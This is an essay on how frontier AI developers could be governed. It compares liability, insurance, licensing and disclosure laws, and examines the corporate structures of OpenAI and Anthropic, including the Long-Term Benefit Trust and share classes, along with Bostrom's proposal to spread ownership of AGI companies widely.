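The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that profit can steer innovation in the wrong direction as well as make companies careless. Engineers can design AI to replace workers or to let them do new things, and Acemoglu and Johnson think companies put too much effort into replacement. An essay in Prospect treats this choice as one of several about AI that are still open, and criticizes almost everyone in the industry for regarding the outcome as inevitable.

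When a cheaper machine replaces a worker, customers or owners may gain more than the worker loses, so the job loss alone isn't evidence of market failure. The argument also depends on labour costing employers more than it costs society. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year including taxes, and would produce $40,000 worth of output in the next best job. Software that does the same work costs $55,000. The employer saves $5,000 by switching, but society spends $55,000 to free up time worth $40,000, and ends up $15,000 worse off. If many employers make this choice, investment will also shift towards software that replaces clerks and away from software that would have made clerks more productive.

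This failure is harder to correct with rules than the others. The same model might replace one company's clerks and help another company's nurses, and an official would struggle to judge in advance which uses are worthwhile, much as Hayek warned. Taxing labour and machines more equally doesn't require officials to make that judgement, and neither does publicly funding tools that workers want.

### What each remedy would do

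Liability is the most familiar remedy for harm to outsiders. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, which is difficult when even the developer can't fully explain what its model did. Strine would begin with strict liability, so that companies pay for the harm their AI causes whether or not they were careless. Not knowing how the system works would be no defence. Later, courts might excuse a company that could prove its system was safe and more reliable than human judgement. He would also let victims pursue one parent company after another until they reach one that can pay, and individual investors as a last resort.

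However, full liability can make companies too careful. If the delay in the release example cost customers $3 billion, waiting would cost society $5 billion and save only $4 billion. A fully liable company would still wait, because it would compare the $4 billion only with its own $2 billion loss from the delay. This matters more if innovators keep as little of the benefit they create as Nordhaus estimated. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that liability alone may produce excessive caution when a technology's risks are very uncertain.

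Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still has the money. Suppose the same tests would also cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 20% to 4%. If the company expected to pay $12 billion for such an accident, testing would reduce its expected costs by a further $1.9 billion.

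Insurance could in theory give a company the same incentive before anything goes wrong. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout would require the major developers to buy cover for these events from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. The table adds this and other remedies, one at a time, to the release example, in which the company waits only if testing saves it more than $2 billion.

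| Rule | What testing saves the company | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability up to its $50 billion | $0.4 billion | Releases |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance priced by risk | $0.56 billion | Releases |
| The same liability, plus a certain $1 million fine for skipping the test | $0.401 billion | Releases |
| The same liability, plus a certain fine of 3% of $60 billion in revenue | $2.2 billion | Waits |
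| The same liability, plus $12 billion in damages for a smaller accident | $2.3 billion | Waits |
| Liability for all $500 billion, with investors paying what the company can't | $4 billion | Waits |
| A licence that requires the test | Not relevant | Waits |

At the scale insurers can manage, the premium hardly changes the developer's decision. An insurer would have more influence by refusing to cover an untested model, which would make it much like a licensing office with its own money at stake.

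A licence works even if the company is poor or expects a rescue, but the licensing office has to know which tests matter. If it requires the wrong ones, it delays useful products and leaves the danger in place. Disclosure requires less of officials and works by giving buyers, insurers and courts information they can act on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended starting with duties to publish information under clear standards, and argued that early choices matter because they shape later policy. Independent audits can check whether the published information is true.

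### The laws so far

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write detailed safety frameworks (MultiState, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people.

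Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must explain in the report any way the developer departed from the law. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sets out. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but its fines are much larger.

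| Law | In effect | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Optional | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
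| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Not required | Depends on severity | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US pre-release framework | June 2026 | Voluntary government testing | None | None |

None of the three state laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer writes and publishes its own framework, and must then follow it. In the release example, the company could lawfully skip the extra test if its framework never promised one. If the framework did promise one, the company would face a $1 million fine for skipping it, which is trivial beside the $1.6 billion it gains by releasing. The maximum European fine, 3% of revenue, is a more serious deterrent. For Anthropic, it would be about $1 billion based on revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The state laws may still have more effect than their fines alone would, since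 a broken public promise could help a victim prove negligence in court and could alarm customers.

The White House briefly considered requiring developers to prove models safe before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The executive order of June 2026 instead created a voluntary framework in which companies give the government early access, CSIS reports. Yet that same month the government used export controls to block anyone who was not an American citizen from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic did not restore the models until July 1. The government can therefore already cut off most of the world's population from a model, which is much of the power that licensing would give it, but developers have no published safety standard to help them predict when it will use that power.

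### Who ends up writing the rules

The standard objection to this argument is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) suggests that people who distrust large technology companies should ask why Anthropic wants regulation. Start-ups lack the lawyers that established companies have to deal with dozens of state laws. Toner and McCauley share some of this concern. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), they warned of rules that protect early movers from competition and urged lawmakers to act independently of the leading companies.

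The state laws give this version of the objection limited support, because their $500 million threshold spares start-ups the heaviest duties. There is more evidence that companies have weakened the rules. The law professor Katharina Pistor (2024) described how Google and others lobbied fiercely against SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have held developers accountable for critical harm. The governor vetoed it. New York's lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after strong opposition, and California's removed it from SB 53. CSIS found that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. In May 2026, while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging Colorado's AI Act in court, the state replaced it with a weaker law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President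 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Lobbying doesn't prove capture, since companies are sometimes right that a rule is bad. One of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any model they controlled. Later bills in California, New York and Illinois left it out, which could reflect either industry pressure or a reasonable judgement that the requirement went too far. Opponents of regulation also don't always win. Illinois required audits despite the Trump administration's hostility to state AI laws. Another danger is a weak national law that overrides stronger state ones, which Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues is as harmful as having no regulation.

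Strine would allow corporate political spending only under a plan that a large majority of shareholders has approved. At a company like SpaceX, where Musk holds about 84% of the votes, this would change little unless the other shareholders voted separately. It also wouldn't limit what founders spend from their own money.

### Whether law can keep up

Critics also argue that legislation is too slow. City Journal, which recommends that the industry regulate itself, quotes the law scholar Aram Gavoor's complaint that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". There is good evidence for this complaint. The European Union had to rework its AI Act because ChatGPT appeared during the drafting. In Congress, eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills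 Cleared Committee this Summer* that their sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

Some remedies don't need a new statute each time the technology changes. Courts can apply general liability law to a system that didn't exist when legislators wrote it, although they act only after someone has been harmed. Illinois requires developers to review their safety frameworks every year. Lawfare proposes federally supervised self-regulation, modelled on the body through which American securities brokers police one another. Industry experts could then update detailed rules quickly, while a public agency kept the power to overrule them. But such a body would be an obvious target for capture, so the supervising agency would need its own experts.

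States can usually act faster than Congress, but their rules then differ from one state to the next. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws.

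Obernolte's proposals originally included a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the federal frontier safety bill, outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, so a state could still respond to a danger that Congress had missed.

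## Writing a public purpose into the company

An AI developer's directors can know what its staff discovered in testing last week, while even a legislature that acts quickly can't. People who want to write a public purpose into the company hope that directors will act on such knowledge even when it costs money and no law requires it. To do so, directors need permission to give up profit and protection from investors who might replace them for it.

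### Why the founders took investors' money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and hoped to raise $1 billion in donations, but by its own count it received about $130.5 million. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to a reading of its prospectus on the blog thezvi. No donor has offered that much.

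The founders of both companies also believed that staying small would achieve little. They reasoned that if others were going to build very capable AI anyway, a careful developer could do more good by working on the strongest models, studying their dangers and showing the industry how to handle them. This work required money from investors, but investors who elect the board can replace directors who turn down too much profit. The founders therefore sold investors a claim on profits and withheld much of the power to choose directors. Anthropic wanted a legal design that would commit it to safety and still let investors earn a return, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

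The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that others would build the technology anyway. A careful company that joins a race adds a competitor to it, and if several groups each justify joining by pointing to the rest, the race goes faster than any of them wanted.

The assumption that investors would accept shares without control has held up better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That doesn't prove that giving shareholders less control improves performance,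 since the most sought-after companies are also best able to insist on such terms.

### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the public purpose in the company's charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's public purpose, as stated in its *Form S-1* (2026), is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

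The statute attaches no weights to these interests, and the law lets directors put the public first but hardly ever compels them to. In the earlier example of the developer with $50 billion to lose, further testing would cost the company a net $1.6 billion and spare everyone else an expected $3.6 billion. Directors of an ordinary company who chose to wait would have to argue that waiting served shareholders in the long run. Directors of a PBC could give the $3.6 billion as their reason for waiting, but they could also release the model at once. A Delaware court will accept either choice if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve.

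Under the statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. A hospital that suffers because directors ignored the public purpose can't sue them for that failure, though it can still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the company. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a well-funded campaign group could afford. The group would still have to show that the directors never weighed the public interest or weighed it absurdly. Most shareholders with enough shares to sue stand to gain when directors choose profit, so they have little reason to bring such a case.

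At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. Delaware law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have it audited by an outsider, though the company's own charter or bylaws can.

The form makes the clearest difference when someone offers to buy the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price for its shareholders. A PBC's directors can turn down the highest bidder because they think it would be careless with the technology. The directors decide whether to use that freedom, and they may lose it. Since 2020 a company has been able to drop its public purpose with the board's approval and a simple majority of the votes, unless its charter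 requires more. Delaware previously required two-thirds.

Anthropic has warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. The company might delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic promised to put returns first.

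### Capping what investors can earn

In 2019 OpenAI went further by setting up a business under the nonprofit's control and capping investors' returns at a multiple of their investment. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for 1% of everything the business ever pays out, with the total return capped at $1 billion. If the business pays out $60 billion, the investor receives $600 million and the cap has no effect. If it pays out $250 billion, the investor's 1% would be $2.5 billion, but the cap limits the investor to $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $1.5 billion.

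A cap can also make investors more cautious. Suppose returns are capped at 100 times the investment, and a company must choose between a careful plan that would certainly return 100 times and a reckless one with an even chance of returning 300 times or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth 150 times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only 50 times, so the same investor prefers the careful plan. But if the careful plan returns 20 times and the reckless one has an even chance of 60 times or nothing, neither can reach the cap. The reckless plan is worth 30 times on average with or without it, and the investor still prefers that plan. A cap as high as 100 times therefore affects investors' attitude to risk only when enormous returns are possible.

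The cap could block an excessive payout but not a dangerous release. It sent profits above the cap to the nonprofit without reducing what the business could make, so the nonprofit's directors could expect a great deal of money for good causes if the business grew very large. The directors could enforce the cap, backed by the state attorneys general who supervise charities, but they could also agree to give it up. In October 2025, after a long fight over its conversion, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

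### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's investors can now earn unlimited returns, and so can the Foundation. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it gains $2.6 billion for each $10 billion added to the value of the business. Its directors can't keep that money, but they may believe that more of it would help humanity, which gives even an unselfish director a reason to favour growth.

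The Foundation's control rests partly on commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their agreement not to oppose the restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California confirms the Foundation's power over the board. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This goes well beyond Delaware's balancing duty, because a director who votes to release a model over a safety objection can't lawfully cite the revenue that would be lost by holding it back.

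The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is best placed to use this power. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the business's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

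If the chief executive ignored the committee, the Foundation could dismiss the directors of the business and appoint others who would enforce the committee's decision. But nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so most of them would have to dismiss themselves. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied mission guardians with Idan Reiter, doubts that the restructuring constrains these directors any more than the old arrangement constrained the board that briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Fried thinks the current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). But a governance structure may last for decades, and future directors could be quite different.

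The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court if it broke its undertakings. Investors can't remove the attorneys general, which makes them more independent than any director. But they rely on OpenAI for much of what they know about events inside the company, and they have other state legal work to do. They could also relax the conditions. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill is more positive about the settlement. She told Stokel-Walker that it protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit giving out grants with little control over the business.

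### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separates financial ownership from control more thoroughly than OpenAI does. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it had five classes of shares, three of which carried votes but no claim on the company's value.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | No expiry |
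| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most directors | No expiry |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters | When Class F ends |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of general votes | When fewer than three founders have belonged to that company for 90 days |

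Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out that the powers of Class F and Class T shouldn't be added together, because they apply to different decisions. The founders can defeat a shareholder resolution calling for faster releases, or an investors' candidate for one of the seats the Trust doesn't fill, but they have no vote on the directors the Trust elects.

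Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the public vote, which leaves the decision to the shareholders the founders would otherwise outvote. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split evenly over a resolution, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the resolution passes.

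The seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg explains that each can give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the Class F vote. If all seven did, they would control half the general votes while owning about 0.2% of the company's value. They would gain little personally from putting profit before safety, but they would also lose little if they ran the business badly, and nobody else could outvote them.

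### What the Trust can and cannot stop

The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In late October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi considers the group capable of general governance but not specialised in AI safety. That gap matters less if the trustees' main job is to choose good directors than if they have to decide whether those directors have misjudged a danger.

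The trustees can't halt a release themselves. Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, NDTV Profit notes. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could then order a delay or replace the chief executive.

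This might work for a dispute that lasts months, but it would be awkward for a release due within days. It is also unclear whether a release has to go to the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such a question. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The exemption is available because the Trust controls the board.

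The Trust also receives advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) suggests that this notice is meant to let the Trust's directors prevent the transfer. This is one of the few decisions where the rules ensure that the Trust hears in time to act.

The Trust can fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but this doesn't guarantee it a majority if the trustees leave one empty. loops found that one of the four was still vacant in early October 2026, after a director resigned in May. Directors elected by the Trust therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the deciding vote in a tie. During those months, they could not have outvoted the other directors on a decision to delay a model, though the trustees could have restored the majority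 at any time by filling the seat.

### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority (a set share of the votes well above half) agreed. It also said that the company, or shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. The charter contained no way to override the Trust without its consent, so loops inferred that any such rule must be in the agreement.

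Fried considers this "kill switch" the best feature of Anthropic's design. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in the direction the trustees favour, but will back off before they do investors serious harm. He argues that guardians whom investors couldn't easily remove hurt investors and set back their own cause at OpenAI and at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent directors fell out with its owner, Unilever. But he and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third, Anthropic, has yet to go through a serious conflict, so these cases can't establish which design works.

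Critics of the Trust worry instead that it may be too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the Trust exists to act against people with huge sums at stake, and that its founding document could easily leave it unable to do so, even if nobody intended that. A kill switch limits the harm reckless trustees can do, but it also weakens brave ones. If trustees give way whenever investors are angry enough, they can protect the public only when doing so costs investors fairly little.

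Since the listing, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Trust, according to thezvi. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their number of votes depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes. Outside investors still can't outvote the founders.

This protects the mission from a hostile fund better than letting investors overrule the Trust would. But an independent Trust is most valuable when the founders themselves have gone wrong, perhaps because they have talked themselves into a dangerous release or want to stay ahead of a rival. In that case, the founders would need only the employees' support to overrule the Trust that is trying to restrain them. Employees might refuse, but they might also side with the leaders they work for, particularly if they expect to become rich when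 the model succeeds.

Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, Class F and Class E both disappear, and the Trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that a buyer who dislikes the mission can't replace all the ordinary directors at once. If somebody with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Trust's own share, the directors would still have to follow the public purpose in the charter, but enforcement would depend mainly on the weak right to sue that Delaware gives shareholders.

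### Guardians without a scoreboard

All these devices depend on somebody who can recognise a benefit to humanity and is willing to insist on it. Companies have well-tried ways to make managers pursue profit, such as paying them in shares, comparing their results with those of competitors and dismissing them after a bad year. Profit figures need some interpretation, but accountants can explain them, and investors make their own judgement through the share price every trading day. Anthropic, for example, recorded a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose largely because the company had become more valuable, and its operations brought in cash.

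Nobody can produce a similar figure for benefit to humanity. Anthropic's stated purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which it later changed to humanity's long-term benefit, according to charter documents quoted by Willison (2026). Neither wording would settle a real dispute. One director might want to release a medical model immediately because of the lives it would save, while another might want three more months of tests because of the deaths it could cause, and both could cite the charter. The economist Michael Jensen made this objection more generally in 2001. He argued that if managers must serve several goals and have no rule for trading one off against another, they can justify almost anything and nobody can hold them to account.

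Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year under an idle trustee and half that under a diligent one. Over five years, the idle trustee has a 95.1% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the diligent one 97.5%. Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should be only 50.6% confident that the trustee is diligent after five years without a catastrophe. A bonus for every safe year would therefore reward both almost equally.

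A trustee who intervenes is even harder to judge. If a delay costs $2 billion in revenue, everyone can see the loss, but no one can see a disaster that the delay prevented, so a trustee who was right to intervene looks just like one who panicked over nothing. Trustees who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to stay quiet, unless the people whose opinion they value can examine the evidence themselves.

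Guardians of the public interest could protect it less well if they were paid for something easier to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only one of a job's tasks is easy to measure, strongly rewarding that task can draw effort away from the others. Directors who own many shares will tend to watch the share price more closely. If they received a bonus for each safety test the company completed, they might approve many easy tests and avoid the one most likely to find something alarming. Anthropic avoids the shareholding problem by giving its trustees no financial stake. This removes a reason to favour profit, but doesn't give the trustees a reason to work hard or risk a fight with the founders.

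Outsiders can judge how guardians reach their decisions. They can ask whether the trustees read the test results before a release, consulted experts who disagreed with management, and estimated both the risk of releasing and what would be lost by waiting. A trustee who made a careful decision that turned out badly would then be judged more favorably than one who was merely lucky. To judge trustees this way, the public needs to know what they did and why. But as loops pointed out, before the listing the Trust had no duty to make any public filings about the agreement that governs it.

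## Spreading the shares as widely as possible

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who protects its interests. Supporters of wide share ownership would instead make members of the public part-owners of the AI companies. If everyone on Earth held an equal share with an equal vote, a company could not profit at the expense of outsiders, because everyone would be an owner. No serious proposal goes that far. The existing ones differ in how many people would own shares and whether those people would get votes or only money.

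### A company open to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that for-profit companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people, funds and governments everywhere be allowed to buy shares in them. By AGI he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, jobs and national security. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and could forbid a release or halt development. In return it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. A dangerous project would then need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas one in a state laboratory would need only the government's.

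In Bostrom's illustration, a company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and founders could receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. Rival countries could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% each. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to spread widely, but these share classes could easily concentrate the votes. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

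Bostrom offers the model for comparison with others and doesn't claim much confidence in it. He regards the present system as a rough version of the model, and it has become a closer one since he wrote. Small investors can now buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, and OpenAI has filed for a listing.

### Property, peace and speed

One of Bostrom's reasons for spreading the shares widely is that courts have long experience of protecting shareholders. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes, and foreigners can also sue under it. A treaty is easier to escape, since Congress can override it with a later statute. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share atomic research during and after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946.

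Bostrom concedes that property rights have sometimes failed as well, notably when the government froze foreigners' assets during security crises. Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product. When the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign investor could have kept all their shares but lost access to both models.

Bostrom also hopes that wide ownership would help keep the peace, because rich and influential shareholders would oppose any seizure of the company and rival countries would have less to gain by racing it. In a simple model, whoever builds AGI first wins a prize worth V, and a rival country owns a fraction s of the leading company. Each percentage point of the chance of winning that the rival takes from the leader gains it 1% of V but lowers the value of its shares by s × 1% of V. At the 20% limit, share ownership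 cuts the rival's financial incentive to race by a fifth, but it leaves the military incentive unchanged. He accepts that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their projects today.

His last reason is that the plan could start soon. It needs no treaty and little public money, and the companies and their investors would probably accept it. A project run by the United Nations would include more people, but governments might take years to set it up, and the powerful could refuse to join. Starting soon matters most if AGI is only a few years away.

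Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad so that no government could seize everything at once. But a government that can't seize a data centre may not be able to inspect it or switch it off either, a drawback he passes over rather quickly.

### Is a stock market fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that a stock market shares the benefits of AI more equally than a national project would, though most people would expect the reverse. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for them. He gets 0.96 for an American project that belonged equally to every American and to nobody else.

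The Gini coefficient of 0.96 comes from a curve that ranks everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest and plots the fraction of the total that the people up to each point own between them. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population and own the national project equally, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The region under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or 0.958, which rounds to 0.96. Whenever a fraction p of humanity owns everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − p.

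The same formula shows that the stock market's advantage is modest. Its coefficient of 0.91 is what we would get if 9% of humanity owned everything in equal shares. The ranking also depends on the country's population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese project shared equally among them would score 0.83, which is clearly better than the stock market. A joint project of the United States and the European Union would score about the same as the stock market. These figures support Bostrom's case against an American national project, but not a general case against public ownership.

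In fairness to him, the figure of 0.958 rests on the assumption that a national project would really belong to the citizens. But even Harry Truman, as vice-president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, until he became president.

The comparison looks worse for the stock market if we count votes instead of money. Suppose a few founders hold a fraction f of the votes, and the rest are spread as unequally as the world's shares, with a coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for votes is then 1 − (1 − f) × 0.09.

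| Who has the votes | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Shareholders worldwide, in proportion to their shares | 0.91 |
| Founders with 50.1%, as in Anthropic's general votes | 0.955 |
| All Americans equally, and nobody else | 0.958 |
| One founder with 84%, as at SpaceX | 0.986 |

On this measure, Anthropic's arrangement is almost exactly as unequal as an ideal American project, and SpaceX's is more unequal than either.

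Fund managers also cast many of the remaining votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom likens them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many people. But voters can dismiss a representative they dislike, while people whose pensions are invested in an index fund seldom know how its manager voted.

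The calculation doesn't include safety. Whether a company belonged equally to everyone or had very unequal ownership, it could be careful or it could release a dangerous model.

### What readers of the proposal objected to

A person with no savings can't buy shares and so has no vote. Bostrom replies that the same person would have even less influence over an American state project or a private company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest. The comparison is fair, but buying shares for the poor depends on institutions with money to spare. La Región's *Los fondos soberanos y la inteligencia artificial, socios a largo plazo* (2026) cites estimates by the accounting firm PwC that large public investors put about $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025. The ten largest hold 41% of such investors' combined assets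 and the top fifty hold 77%, while most poor countries have no comparable investor.

Others objected to the windfall for founders and early investors. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader recalled turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. The reader thought it unfair to legitimise vast gains for people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He added that society could criticise them on moral grounds, and governments could raise taxes on the very rich.

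One possibility he mentioned was an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Even Elon Musk, whose entire fortune only recently passed that figure, would be unlikely to owe it. Bostrom's model allows much heavier taxes, as long as they stay well short of 100%, and the objection is much weaker if governments actually impose them. But the objection is also about power, and taxing founders' gains doesn't reduce their votes.

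Another participant pointed out that investors in an AI company lose money if they help bring about rules that reduce its value. The comment was about early investors, but the same incentive is a serious problem for any plan to turn millions of people into shareholders. Bostrom counts on those shareholders to resist a seizure, but they might resist an expensive safety rule just as firmly.

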